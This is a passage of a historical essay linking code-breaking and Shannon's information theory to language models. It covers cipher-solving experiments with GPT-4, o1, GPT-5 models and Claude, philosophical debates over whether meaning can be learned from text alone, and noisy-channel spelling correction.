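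Bengio and colleagues at the University of Montreal joined the two lines in *A Neural Probabilistic Language Model* (2003). They began with the problem that had stopped Shannon at word pairs. With a vocabulary of 100,000 words, a full table for runs of ten words would need 10^50 entries. Their network gave each word an embedding, combined the embeddings of the last few words, and calculated a probability for every possible next word. It learned the embeddings and the calculation together. A network trained on "The cat is walking in the bedroom" can give a reasonable probability to "A dog was running in a room", because "cat" and "dog" have similar embeddings. The best n-gram model they tested predicted less well, with a perplexity about 24 per cent higher on one collection of text and 8 per cent higher on another.

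The transformer, the design behind today's models, came from translation. Ashish Vaswani and colleagues, most of them at Google, introduced it in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017) and tested it on English to German and English to French. The transformer extends the weighted mixture of words that the Montreal translation network used. For each token, the network scores every token available to it, converts the scores into weights that add up to one, and uses them to mix in information from those tokens. A token 5,000 places back can therefore count as much as the one just before, which is impossible in a table of n-grams. The network calculates the scores by comparing "queries" with "keys", which are unrelated to cipher keys. In 2018 OpenAI trained the decoder half of a transformer to predict the next token of ordinary text, and called the result GPT.

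Large language models use hardly any of the code-breakers' techniques. They do not need Turing's formula, because a neural network never gives an unseen sequence a probability of exactly zero. They are trained by backpropagation instead of the Princeton method that IBM used, and they have no channel model. In technique, IBM's 1993 translation system was much closer to code-breaking than GPT is.

Large language models did inherit the way researchers state the problem and score the answers. Bengio and colleagues compared their network with smoothed n-gram models, like the one Katz had built at IBM, using perplexity, an IBM measure based on Shannon's entropy. This is a documented route from the 1945 report. The evidence that the prediction task itself came from code-breaking is weaker, since Markov counted letters in Pushkin out of interest in probability theory, and Elman was studying how minds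 process sequences. Without code-breaking, researchers would probably still have trained networks to predict the next word, though they might have scored them differently.

### Language models on ciphers

A shift cipher like Caesar's is easy to undo for anyone who knows how many places each letter moves. McCoy and colleagues gave GPT-4 that number and an example, then asked it to decode 100 ordinary sentences at each of the 25 possible shifts, so they were testing decryption rather than code-breaking.

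| Shift | Where it occurs in ordinary text | Sentences GPT-4 decoded correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Explanations of ciphers | 82% |
| 3 | Explanations of Caesar's cipher | 76% |
| 13 | Online forums, to hide spoilers and puzzle answers | 51% |
| 2 | Rarely | 2% |
| The other 21 | Rarely | Under 3% |

Someone who can shift letters by one and by three can also shift them by two, but GPT-4's success with a shift depended on how common it was in the model's training text. A shift of 13 is about 60 times as common on the web as a shift of 2. Shift ciphers are useful for testing this effect, as Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024) point out in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, because the number of steps a shift requires has little to do with how often people use it.

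GPT-4's mistakes were often fluent. Given a sentence whose letters had been shifted by 12, it produced "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." The correct answer was "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning."

McCoy and colleagues explain this with the noisy-channel rule, under which the most probable output is the one that maximises P(output) × P(input given output). If the model had learned the cipher perfectly, only one output could have produced the input, and P(output) would not matter. If it has learned the cipher imperfectly, several outputs remain possible, and the most probable is the one most like ordinary English. McCoy and colleagues do not claim that GPT-4 literally multiplies these two numbers, but their explanation correctly predicts that it does worse when the right answer is an unlikely sentence. With a shift of 13, its accuracy fell from 51 per cent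 on likely sentences to 13 per cent on unlikely ones such as "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?"

Reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, do much better. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated the tests on an early version of OpenAI's o1. It did about equally well with shifts of 12 and 13 on likely sentences, but still did better with 13 on less likely ones. Its accuracy ranged from 47 per cent on the least likely sentences to 92 per cent on the most likely. It also wrote more reasoning for the rarer shift. McCoy and colleagues suggested that a model could avoid the problem by running a program, which current chatbots can do. A few lines of code can shift letters by any amount equally well.

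Code-breaking, where the model has no key, is harder. *CipherBank* (Li, Pei and colleagues, 2025) tested models including o1 on classical ciphers that human cryptanalysts can solve, and the best model scored 45.14.

In *RASHID*, Bafna, Shim and colleagues (2026) relied on this weakness to test whether a model can learn a new language from materials in its prompt. Any language with good dictionaries is already in the training data, so they disguised ten real languages with letter substitution, replacing vowels with vowels and consonants with consonants, and presented each as newly discovered. French became "Gerestal", in which *Ceci est une phrase* is "Qâqi âlz ùsâ nyfélâ".

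GPT-5.1's translations into English improved a little when it was given word meanings, three translated examples and notes on grammar, but only 11.9 per cent scored better than the worst possible mark, and the researchers judged the output unusable. The model did better with a dictionary that covered almost every word.

To check that GPT-5.1 was not breaking the cipher internally, the researchers asked it to decipher 150 passages in five languages, step by step. Its decipherments were close to random. It consistently mistook the disguised Hindi, French, Turkish and Telugu for English, and Polish was the only language it often recognised. Even when a passage was in an Indian script, it identified the language as English and claimed that the cipher replaced English letters or words with Indian characters. This may be the same bias that McCoy and colleagues found, since English is the most likely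 guess for a model trained mostly on English.

By Shannon's formula, roughly 50 letters of ciphertext should be enough to break Bafna and colleagues' French cipher if French is about as redundant as English, since the key is about 120 bits even with accented letters. Bafna and colleagues argue that it would take a considerable amount of ciphertext. But the passages were whole paragraphs, which contained enough information to determine the key, and GPT-5.1 failed to find it. Older programs can do this, and Shen and Smith's small network, trained only on substitution ciphers, solves most English ones of that length perfectly. Bafna and colleagues accept that a model might succeed with different training or instructions.

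Later models have done better on real messages. In *Solving Historical Ciphers with AI*, Antal, Pavuk and Zajac (2026) gave GPT-5.2 photographs of enciphered postcards, mostly from the early twentieth century. It transcribed and solved one that used 1 for A, 2 for B and so on, and used the context to correct most of its copying errors. On a card with a mixed alphabet of letters, numbers and signs, it recovered only five words, though these were enough for a person to work out the rest. It failed on Pigpen, a cipher that replaces letters with pieces of a grid, until the researchers supplied the key or told it to look for one online.

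In August 2026 Claude Fable 5.1 took 44 minutes to solve a cipher that people had been trying to read for centuries. Sir Thomas Urquhart, a Scottish royalist, printed two lines of 32 numbers at the end of a book in 1653. *Claude Fable 5.1 Solves the Cyphral Distich* (Jaff, 2026) reports that earlier solvers had tried frequency analysis and various kinds of substitution. Claude linked the numbers to the 32 numbered passages printed just before them. The first number in each line picks out a word in the first passage, the second number a word in the second, and so on, and the initials of these words spell a rhyming prayer for Charles II.

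By Shannon's standard the solution is beyond doubt. The chance that a wrong rule would turn 64 numbers into sensible English is about 10^−45, so even in billions of tries Claude would almost certainly not have found one by luck. The same idea, with pages in place of passages, solved all but nine letters of a longer cipher that Urquhart had published a year earlier. Jaff says it was not an extraordinary feat of cryptanalysis, and that Claude mainly persisted and picked a problem it could solve. Claude needed to read the book, because the same number stands for different letters in different places and counting would not have helped.

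Modern ciphers leave no letter statistics to count. In 2026, AI systems found new weaknesses in some cryptographic schemes through mathematical reasoning about how the schemes work, not through the statistics of language. That March, *Securing Cryptography in the Age of Quantum Computing and AI* (2026) still held that language models could not attack the underlying mathematics. Schneier (2026) reports in *Measuring LLMs’ Ability to Perform Cryptanalysis* that by July an Anthropic model had found new attacks on Hawk, a proposed signature scheme that uses lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions), and on a weakened version of the AES cipher. Anthropic said in a statement quoted by Willison (2026) that neither attack has a practical effect on today's computer systems. In the 191 tasks of *CryptanalysisBench* (2026), models also found a way to recover the key of an encryption scheme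 called SpoC by exploiting a flaw in its design, and an error in the published security proof of another scheme, KINDI. As far as the researchers know, both findings were new.

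## 1949–2026: The argument over whether meaning can be recovered from text alone

A code-breaker does not need a theory of meaning. Gilman recovered a Turkish message without knowing Turkish, and Shannon's cryptanalyst uses only the probabilities of messages. Lacking such a theory does no harm as long as somebody understands the language of the plaintext.

Weaver treated translation as code-breaking when he said that a Russian article was really written in English. If so, a program that finds the right English has also found the meaning, without anyone having to define meaning.

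### Weaver's semantic receiver

In the month that he finished his memorandum, Weaver also wrote about meaning for a general audience. Weaver (1949), in *The Mathematics of Communication*, divided the problems of communication into three levels:

- Technical problems concern how accurately the symbols arrive.
- Semantic problems concern how closely the receiver's interpretation matches what the sender meant.
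- Problems of influence, or effectiveness, concern whether the message makes the receiver act as the sender wanted.

Shannon's theory dealt with the technical level, and Weaver warned readers not to confuse its "information" with meaning. Information measures how much choice the sender has. A sender choosing between two messages transmits one unit of information, even if one message is the King James Bible and the other is "Yes".

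Weaver still thought the theory could help with the other two levels. He suggested adding a "Semantic Receiver" box to Shannon's diagram. The ordinary receiver turns the signal back into words, and the semantic receiver would then put those words through a "second decoding", which would match the statistics of their meaning to what the audience could take in. Another box, "Semantic Noise", would stand for distortions of meaning that a speaker introduces by accident.

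Weaver's "second decoding" brought the code-breaker's assumption into the theory of communication. It implies that meaning is a further message behind the words, which the right statistics would reveal. Weaver did not explain what a decoded meaning would look like or how to check it, and his own article gives a reason for doubt. If Mr X may not have understood Mr Y, he wrote, Mr Y cannot completely settle the matter by talking more, because Mr X, if asked whether he understands, might reply "Certainly I do" without having understood the question. Weaver illustrated this with a question in Polish and an answer in Japanese.

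DuPont thinks Weaver either misunderstood Shannon's theory or bent it to suit his plan for translation. Weaver used the words "disappointing and bizarre" about Shannon's concept of information, but DuPont reads them as Weaver admitting how his own changes to the theory must seem. Weaver also wrote that a complete account of translation would have to consider meaning as well as information.

### Bar-Hillel and Carnap's measure of content

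Bar-Hillel, who later argued against fully automatic translation, worked with Carnap in the early 1950s on a way to measure a sentence's content. They complained that impatient scientists were applying Shannon's theory in fields where "information" meant content.

They began with a simple artificial language and listed every state of the world that it could describe. A sentence is true in some of these states and rules out the others. Its content is the share it rules out. They also defined a measure in bits, −log₂ of the share in which the sentence is true. Suppose the language describes three people, each of whom is young or old and male or female. There are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 possible states. If they are equally likely, the two measures come out like this:

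| Sentence | States in which it is true | Content | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee is young or not young | 64 | 0 | 0 |
| Lee is young or female | 48 | 0.25 | 0.4 |
| Lee is young | 32 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Lee is young and female | 16 | 0.75 | 2 |
| All three are young | 8 | 0.875 | 3 |
| Lee is young and not young | 0 | 1 | Infinite |

A contradiction has the most content because it rules out everything. Carnap and Bar-Hillel accepted this odd result and said that such a sentence is "too informative to be true".

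Carnap and Bar-Hillel's formula for bits looks like Shannon's, but it uses the probability that a message is true rather than the probability that someone will send it. A clerk who reports "All three are young" every hour, whatever happens, gives the receiver no information in Shannon's sense, yet the sentence still has a content of 0.875. Weaver's example of an improbable string, "Constantinople fishing nasty pink", carries a lot of information in Shannon's sense but has no content, because it is not a statement.

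This separated the two notions clearly, but it does not help a code-breaker. The theory starts with a language whose rules already specify which states make each sentence true, whereas someone who has only the text would have to discover those rules.

### Quine's rival manuals

The Harvard philosopher W. V. Quine argued in *Word and Object* (1960) that no amount of evidence could settle which of several competing translations is correct. He imagined a linguist trying to translate an unknown language with no interpreter and no related language to help, a task he called radical translation.

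A rabbit runs past and a speaker says "Gavagai". The linguist guesses that this means "rabbit" and tests the guess by asking "Gavagai?" in various situations. But wherever there is a rabbit, there are also undetached parts of a rabbit, and a brief stage in a rabbit's life. Pointing cannot distinguish them. The linguist could ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one, but must first translate the speaker's words for "the same". Anyone who prefers "rabbit part" can translate those words as "part of the same rabbit as", and the answers will still fit.

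Quine concluded that rival translation manuals could fit everything the speakers are disposed to say but contradict one another, and that there would be no fact about which manual was right.

Shannon's unicity distance seems to promise the opposite, since beyond a certain length of ciphertext only one sensible solution remains. The two results do not conflict, because they start from different assumptions:

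| | Unicity distance | Radical translation |
|---|---|---|
| What the solver is looking for | A message that someone wrote in a known language | An English equivalent that no speaker ever had in mind |
| Possible solutions | A fixed list of keys | Any manual that fits the evidence |
| Wrong solutions | Turn a long text into nonsense | Make up for one odd translation with another |
| Evidence | The ciphertext | What speakers say, where they say it, and how they answer questions |

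By Bayes' theorem, an observation changes the odds between two solutions only if they assign it different probabilities. If the odds on one translation manual against another are 3 to 1, and each possible observation is as probable under one as under the other, the odds will still be 3 to 1 after a million observations. When a solution has a rival like this, no amount of text can rule the rival out, so there is no unicity distance. The food-chain example of Goldwasser and colleagues has the same problem on a small scale when two animals eat the same things and have the same predators.

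A decipherment program would translate "Gavagai" as "rabbit", because English writers mention rabbits far more often than undetached rabbit parts, and the language model in the noisy-channel rule reflects that preference. Quine expected the linguist to choose "rabbit" too, but said that the choice came from the linguist's own habits and not from the evidence. His explanation is also a fair description of how Ravi and Knight's program deciphered Spanish using an English language model.

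Chomsky replied that Quine had merely described the normal situation in science, where several theories can fit the same data. Quine answered that translation has a further problem, because even the whole truth about nature would not show which manual was right. The philosopher Gareth Evans pointed out in 1975 that rival manuals are harder to defend when words combine. If "gavagai" means "rabbit part", then "white gavagai" should apply to the white foot of a brown rabbit, and the speakers would presumably reject this. The rival's defender then has to reinterpret "white" and every other sentence that contains it. Nobody has written a complete rival manual for a real language, so it is unclear how far such repairs can go.

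### The octopus

Quine's linguist can see the rabbit as well as hear the speaker. In *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), Bender and Koller (2020) asked what a system could learn from words alone. They define form as anything observable in language, such as marks on a page, and meaning as a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is a "communicative intent" that a person can use e to convey. To understand is to get from e to i. They argue that because intents are about things outside language, a system trained only on expressions cannot learn the pairs, however much text it has.

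Bender and Koller's example has two English speakers, A and B, stranded on separate islands and exchanging messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it is good at statistics and learns to predict B's replies. One day it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. Small talk goes well. When A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, the octopus doesn't know what a coconut is, but it can reply "Cool idea, great job!" because B used to say such things. Then a bear attacks A, who has only a few sticks and asks for help. Bender and Koller say the octopus would now fail.

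Bender and Koller put the bear question to GPT-2, a language model from 2019, which replied, "You're not going to get away with this!" Today's chatbots give sensible advice, but that is a poor test of the argument because they were trained on far more text than two islanders' messages. They have also learned from people's ratings of their answers, and many have learned from pictures. Bender and Koller accept that a system can learn meaning from data that go beyond form.

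According to *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), the messages sent by the octopus in Bender and Koller's thought experiment would lack intrinsic meaning even if they seemed sensible to people in every situation. No test of a chatbot's answers could refute that view. Bender and Koller made a bolder claim, predicting that a system trained only on form would fail a sufficiently sensitive test.

They also cite studies in which English-learning infants picked up Mandarin sound distinctions from short sessions with a Mandarin speaker but not from television or radio, and Dutch children who chose to watch German television did not learn German. This is good evidence about children but weaker evidence about machines, which learn differently and from vastly more text.

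In 1990, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad connected the problem with code-breaking. He argued that nobody could learn Chinese as a first language from a Chinese dictionary written in Chinese, because each definition leads only to more Chinese. Cryptologists seem to manage something similar with ancient languages, he added, but only because they already have a first language and experience of the world.

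### What a learner can get from text

Bender and Koller's critics pointed out that text often contains clues about meaning, such as programmers' tests stating that two expressions have the same value. Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, worked out how much a learner could gain from such clues. Their learner can make unlimited queries about whether two expressions have the same value in a given context. It succeeds if it can then tell, in every context, which expressions are equal.

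The learner can succeed if each expression always has the same value, as in arithmetic. It goes through all possible strings in a fixed order and stops at the first one equal to its expression. It would stop at "8" for both "2+6" and "4+4", which shows that they are equal without any information about how "8" is used to count things in the world.

The learner can fail if values depend on context. In Merrill and colleagues' example, each program contains a number n and prints whether n is less than M, a secret number that may be infinite. The learner must determine whether "n is less than M" always has the same value as "True". If the answer is yes for every n up to a million, M could be infinite or it could be 1,000,001. Testing more numbers doesn't settle the question, because M could still be finite but larger than any number tested. Merrill and colleagues compare M to a "cryptographic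 key", because anyone who knows it can understand the programs.

Shannon's formula gives the same result. A secret number up to a million is a key of about 20 bits, and 20 yes-or-no questions are enough to find it, since each answer can halve the possibilities. A number with no upper limit is a key of unlimited size, so no fixed number of questions is enough. The proof therefore depends on there being infinitely many possible languages and on a learner that must never make a mistake. Merrill and colleagues say they prove nothing about natural languages, though they expect a similar result to hold for those languages.

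Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, object to the assumption that meaning depends on a link to objects. People understand "justice", which is not an object, and "aphid-sized accordion", though no such thing exists. Examples of postage stamps don't determine what "postage stamp" means either, since a country could issue stamps made of clear glass or larger than a house. Something is a stamp because people pay for it and attach it to a letter to have the letter delivered. On this view, called conceptual role theory, a word gets its meaning from its relations to other concepts, and a model can learn many of these relations from text because people's concepts shaped the text.

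Piantadosi and Hill treat reference as one optional part of a word's role. They do not claim that language models have everything people have, and they agree that the octopus lacks some of what people know about coconuts. Their theory has a weakness that Quine would recognise. If the things in one set are related to one another in exactly the same way as the things in another set, the relations between words cannot show which set the words are about.

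Others accept that words refer to things but deny that each speaker needs contact with those things. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes such an argument by Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen. People can refer to the mathematician Peano without having met him because they belong to a community that has used his name since his lifetime. A language model that learned from the community's writing may inherit the reference in the same way.

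Part of the disagreement is about the word "meaning". *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (2025) uses the logician Gottlob Frege's distinction between a term's reference (the thing it picks out) and its sense (the way it presents that thing). "The morning star" and "the evening star" both refer to Venus but differ in sense. If meaning is reference alone, a model trained on text has none, but its representations could plausibly carry something like sense. In a 2022 survey, about half of the language-processing researchers agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial way.

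### Matching words to pictures

Bender and Koller also imagined a system that learns from a huge amount of English and a large collection of photographs, with nothing to show which words go with which pictures. They thought it "patently unfair" to ask this system how many dogs in a photograph are jumping. Researchers have since tried something similar, using the methods that align the word spaces of two languages.

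In *Do Vision and Language Models Share Concepts?* (2023), Anders Søgaard and colleagues mapped the spaces of image models onto those of language models. For up to 64 per cent of the visual concepts, a correct word was among the 100 nearest to the mapped image, compared with under 1 per cent for the baselines. This is a loose match, because 100 neighbouring words cover a broad class of meanings. Among only the ten nearest words, the best figure was about 20 per cent.

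*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (Ramidi and Scharp, 2026) describes an attempt by Schnaus and colleagues to match pictures with words without any known pairs. Their program compares the distances between pictures with the distances between words and looks for the pairing that makes them agree best. Ten categories have 10!, or about 3.6 million, possible pairings, so the researchers could check them all, and the best one was sometimes completely correct. A larger version learned to sort photographs into ten classes with 51.1 per cent accuracy, compared with 10 per cent for guessing.

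This is the quadratic assignment problem, which Nuhn and Ney had shown to be equivalent to solving a substitution cipher using letter pairs. The program in effect treats the words as a cipher for the pictures, and it partly links the words to things outside language.

Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, went further by using a language model to change an image model's output. For each word, they calculated the direction in a model's internal state that most increases its tendency to produce that word. They used 1,446 words to find a rotation from the directions of Llama 3.1, a model trained only on text, to those of a model that also processes images. The rotation also worked for words they had not used to find it. They then rotated the difference between Llama's "elephant" and "dog" directions and added it to the other model's processing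 of a photograph of a dog. That model identified the animal as an elephant.

The second model had learned from pictures with text, which might explain the match. The researchers therefore repeated the test on image classifiers that had never seen text. They fitted the rotation on fewer than 600 category names and tested it on 120 others. A rotated word usually raised the score of its own category above almost all the rest.

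Murphy and Brostow needed known pairs, which a code-breaker would call known plaintext, to find the rotation. Their results therefore suggest that a few hundred labelled examples can give many other words a reference, but don't show that text alone can. An octopus in this position might be able to pick out a coconut after being shown several hundred other objects.

Why the spaces match is less clear. Some researchers believe models are converging on the structure of reality, an idea they call the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. Ramidi and Scharp think this is unjustified, because the shared structure could also come from the learning algorithms, the way human brains work or conditions on Earth. All the training data come from people, who choose what to photograph as well as what to write about.

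### A limit on single sentences

Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora*, approach the question with Shannon's own measures. They write M for what a speaker means, U for the utterance and C for the context, which speaker and listener share. The uncertainty about the meaning that remains after hearing the utterance is

H(M given U) = H(M given U and C) + I(M; C given U).

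The first term on the right is the uncertainty about the meaning that remains for a listener who knows the context. The second is the information that only the context can provide. Suppose a sentence is equally likely to mean "I have gum" or "you have gum", and the context always makes clear which. The first term is then zero and the second is one bit. Someone who has only the sentence will guess correctly half the time, however many other sentences they have read.

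Cheng and Cotterell turn this into an upper limit on how often any system can recover the meaning from an utterance alone, and test it on Mandarin, whose speakers often leave out pronouns. In about 905,000 lines of television subtitles, 20.3 per cent had a missing pronoun. The limit for identifying the pronoun was about 94 per cent. A simple rule of reading the pronoun if it is there and otherwise guessing "I" was right 85 per cent of the time, and six models, three of which could also process pictures, did little better.

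In another test, people had described one of three coloured squares so that a partner could pick it out. "Darkish red" is enough when the other two squares are blue and green, but it doesn't identify the exact shade. No model beat the calculated limit of 70 per cent for guessing the colour to within a fixed distance.

In code-breaking terms, H(M given U) is Shannon's equivocation, and the context acts as the key. Unlike a key, though, it changes from line to line, so reading more lines does not reveal the context of any particular line.

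The limit is sound, but it applies to a sentence on its own. Cheng and Cotterell count the earlier conversation as context, and a chatbot normally has that conversation in writing. A person reading a single line of subtitles would face the same limit. The result therefore shows that people leave a great deal unsaid, but it is weaker evidence about whether a system that learns from text can understand what they do say.

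### What unsupervised translation shows

Piantadosi and Hill cite the success of translation without parallel text as evidence that models trained on text learn the right relations between concepts. Bender and Koller wrote that if systems trained without parallel text became as accurate as those trained with it, this would seem to contradict their own conclusion, but might instead mean that accurate translation does not require understanding. So far the systems have come close to that accuracy only when the texts in both languages cover the same subjects.

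If the octopus also tapped a cable between two French speakers on similar islands, it might work out that *noix de coco* and "coconut" play the same part in both conversations, and translate one into the other without being able to pick out a coconut. Success at translation therefore doesn't refute Bender and Koller's claim about reference. It also doesn't answer Harnad's point, because the people who judge the translations already know English.

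Machine translation learned from text counts against Bender and Koller's suggestion that text gives only a weak reflection of meaning. If Bar-Hillel was right that translating "The box was in the pen" takes knowledge of boxes and pens, a program that learns to do it from text has learned facts about the world. Anyone who says the program translates without understanding has to say that understanding requires more than knowing which sentences are true and what follows from them. Bender and Koller can say so, because they define meaning as a link to something outside language, but then translation is not evidence for or against a program's understanding.

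### Scholars who object to treating language as code

Humanities scholars have criticised Weaver's idea for different reasons. They are more concerned with what happens to languages when people treat them as codes than with whether a machine can understand a text.

In *Crypto-Monolingualism*, Slater argues that machine translation began with an "ontology of enemy language", a phrase adapted from the historian Peter Galison's account of wartime research that modelled the enemy as a machine. She means that researchers treated language itself as an opponent that resisted decryption, and saw ambiguity and idiom as obstacles. In 1955 Weaver wrote that translation researchers were building a "Tower of Anti-Babel" that would restore some of the "simplicity and power" of a time when everyone could communicate freely. Slater takes this as hostility to the variety of languages. She also distinguishes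 translation, which places one language beside another and creates new meaning, from transcription, in which a machine's code acts on both.

The wartime link is real, but part of Slater's history is doubtful. She traces Wiener's picture of language as code to influences such as Weaver and quotes Weaver's 1947 letter to him as evidence, but Wiener rejected the letter's proposal in his reply.

In a 2003 article on machine translation and global English, Rita Raley argued that machine translation values language only for its basic, usable meaning and favours texts that are easy to translate. She also objected that Weaver's view puts English at the centre and requires a "universal signified", a meaning that stays the same in every language. Lydia Liu made a related argument in 2006 about Shannon's statistics. Once researchers had made printed English the original code, she wrote, all other languages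 would become translations of it.

Mitchell, in *Unweaving Weaver from Contemporary Critiques of Machine Translation*, answers several of these critics. She says that Raley exaggerates Weaver's plans, since Weaver hoped mainly for clumsy but useful translations of technical writing and left out literature. She doubts that a man who collected translations of *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* and wrote a book about them was an enemy of languages. She also rejects the artist Warren Sack's claim that fifty years of poor results had shown that "translation is not a task of decryption", because researchers had not spent those years on Weaver's idea.

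Mitchell accepts that the objection to a universal content has some merit. The charge about English is also partly right. The mathematics does not depend on any particular language, and Knight's group used it to look for Spanish and German plaintext. But companies have trained most language models mainly on English, which probably explains why Llama 2's middle layers favoured English words.

David Golumbia, in *The Cultural Logic of Computation* (2009), attacked what he called computationalism, the belief that computation can explain minds and societies. He thought Weaver had confused languages with codes. People make codes out of languages they already have, so a language cannot itself be a code. Most researchers in statistical translation could agree with this, since even those at IBM did not think their equation described how people translate.

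In *Passwords* (2018), Brian Lennon complicates the other critics' position. He argues that cryptology and philology, the scholarly study of texts, share a long history, so literary scholars cannot treat code-breaking as something outsiders brought to language. Friedman, for example, learned cryptology at a private laboratory in Illinois, where a team was searching the works of Shakespeare for hidden messages from Francis Bacon.

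## 1949–2026: What was treated as noise

In Slater's account, the early translation researchers treated ambiguity and idiom as noise. Weaver's *Recent Contributions to The Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1949) defines noise more narrowly, as anything added to a signal that the sender did not intend, such as static on the radio or a wrong letter in a telegram.

Noise makes a received signal less predictable, so by Shannon's measure the signal carries more information than the sender put in. Weaver called the extra part spurious and subtracted it. But only the total reaches the receiver. To tell the spurious part from the rest, someone has to know or assume what the sender intended.

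Weaver proposed adding a "semantic noise" box to Shannon's diagram of communication, between the speaker and the transmitter, to represent accidental distortions of meaning. He would rename the existing noise box "engineering noise". He suggested that a speaker might allow for semantic noise by adjusting the message so that message and noise together add up to the intended meaning.

He gave no example, but "quite good" would do, since it means fairly good to many British speakers and very good to many Americans. A British reviewer who knows this can write "fairly good" for American readers. The misunderstanding comes from a difference between two kinds of English, not from an error in transmission, and calling that difference noise treats one kind as the standard.

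### What the noisy-channel rule assumes

Anyone who applies the noisy-channel rule to a text assumes that somebody had a clean message in mind, that chance turned it into the text we see, and that the difference is worth nothing once we have the message back. A cipher meets all of these conditions. In Shannon's theory the sender chooses the key independently of the message, so the key contains no information about it, and anyone who has the key gets the exact message back. Other texts fit less well:

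| Observed text | Is there a clean original? | Did chance make the change? | What is lost by undoing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enciphered message | Yes | Yes, through a random key | Nothing |
| Mistyped word | Nearly always | Mostly, though some slips are likelier than others | Very little |
| Scanned page with misread letters | Yes, the printed page | Mostly, though similar shapes get confused | Very little |
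| French sentence treated as distorted English | Only if a translator wrote it from English | No | Distinctions that English does not make |
| Sentence in a dialect | No | No, it follows the dialect's grammar | Some of the meaning, and a sign of who wrote it |
| Pun | No, the writer meant both readings | No | The joke |

Politeness is an example of the fourth kind. French speakers choose between *tu* and *vous* according to how well they know someone, while English has only "you". In IBM's equation, the English "you" becomes *tu* or *vous* at random. If *vous* came up nine times in ten, 0.47 bits per "you" would count as spurious, although the speaker chose the word deliberately.

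In African American English, "he be working" means that he usually works, and "he working" means that he is working now. A program that corrects the first to "he is working" changes its meaning. When an actor in *Richard III* says "this sun of York", the audience is supposed to hear "son" as well, but a speech recogniser has to print one or the other. Slater notes that early researchers kept naming poetry as the limit of what their machines could do. Weaver had mostly been thinking of technical articles, where deliberate double meanings are rare.

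### One misspelling

Spelling correction suits the noisy-channel rule much better. Weaver had pointed out that readers correct misspellings without hesitation because English is so redundant. Some time after 1958, a National Security Agency employee, whose name the agency has removed, described a corrector in *A Program for Correcting Spelling Errors*. It cut every word to four letters, first dropping the letters that people most often get wrong and those in the least important positions. ABSORBENT and ABSORBANT both became ABBT, so the program could replace the misspelling with the correct word. It corrected 89 of 117 common misspellings and got two wrong.

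That program used rough scores instead of probabilities. Kernighan, Church and Gale took the method in *A Spelling Correction Program Based on a Noisy Channel Model* (1990) from speech recognition and credited Jelinek. They assumed that typists know which word they want but that "some noise is added on the way to the keyboard", as Church and Gale put it in *Probability scoring for spelling correction* (1991).

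Their example is "acress". The program first lists every dictionary word that a single slip could turn into "acress". It estimates P(word) from 44 million words of Associated Press news, adding one to each count so that no word gets zero. For P(typo given word), it counts slips. Typists had left out the t in "ct" 55 times in 470,000, for example, which is 117 times in a million. Multiplying the two figures and rescaling gives each word's share:

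| Candidate | Slip | Times in the news text | Slips per million chances | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| acres | Extra s, after the e or after the s | 2,879 | 32 and 34 | 45% |
| actress | t left out | 1,343 | 117 | 37% |
| across | e typed for o | 8,436 | 9.3 | 18% |
| access | r typed for c | 2,280 | 0.2 | 0.1% |
| caress | c and a swapped | 4 | 1.6 | Almost 0 |
| cress | Extra a | 0 | 1.4 | Almost 0 |

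"Acres" ranks first because two different slips produce the typo "acress". But the sentence described a "stellar and versatile acress", so the writer almost certainly meant "actress".

The answer also depends on which English text the word counts come from. *Spelling Correction and the Noisy Channel* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) repeats the calculation with the same slips but counts from a broader collection of American English, and "across" comes out narrowly ahead of "actress". "Acres" was about twice as common in the news text as in this collection. Shannon thought a code-breaker could use rough estimates of how probable each message is, because only extreme errors in them matter much. He was thinking of ciphers, where evidence about the key builds up with every letter. A typo provides only one short piece of evidence, so the language model often determines which correction is chosen.

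In Jurafsky and Martin's counts, "whose" follows "actress" about 170 times as often as it follows "across". When the program takes this neighbouring word into account, it easily picks "actress".

Kernighan and colleagues had no list of typos with their corrections. They started by treating all slips as equally likely, ran the program on the misspellings in a year of news, counted the slips its corrections implied, smoothed the counts with Turing's formula, and repeated the process with the new counts. This is expectation-maximisation again. The program learned its channel model from garbled text alone, as Knight's cipher programs later did.

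To test it, they gave three judges 564 typos with two possible corrections each. At least two judges agreed on one of the corrections in 332 cases:

| Method | Agreement with the judges |
|---|---|
| Language model and channel model | 87% |
| Channel model only | 80% |
| Language model only | 77% |
| First candidate in alphabetical order | 52% |
| Individual judges | 97–99% |

The judges also decided that about a fifth of the 564 "typos" were not mistakes. One was "acquirees", which appeared in a story about company takeovers and was a valid word missing from the dictionary. The program could not leave such a word unchanged.

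Later spelling programs also have to check real words, because between 25 and 40 per cent of spelling errors produce one, as in "fifteen minuets". As a result, they can wrongly change a rare word that the writer meant. Jurafsky and Martin give the example "two of thew", where "thew" is a rare word for muscular strength. They assume that people type 95 per cent of words correctly, but "the" is so much more common after "two of" that the program still rates it 35 times as likely as "thew". If all typing errors became rarer in the same proportion, the program would leave "thew" alone only when typists got fewer than about one word in 670 wrong.

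Programs like this tend to replace correct but rare words, such as people's names, with common ones. Developers therefore add rules that are not part of the equation. Google's corrector had a list of items it could never change, and it replaced a word only if the alternative was more probable by a set margin.

### Noise added on purpose

Developers also add noise to text to train language models. Google's BERT (2018) learned by filling in blanks after a program had hidden about 15 per cent of the tokens in each passage. Facebook's BART (2019) learned to restore passages after a program had cut phrases and shuffled sentences. Unsupervised translation systems used similar training. The noisy-channel assumptions hold here by design, because the program starts from an original text and damages it at random, and nobody wants to keep the damage.

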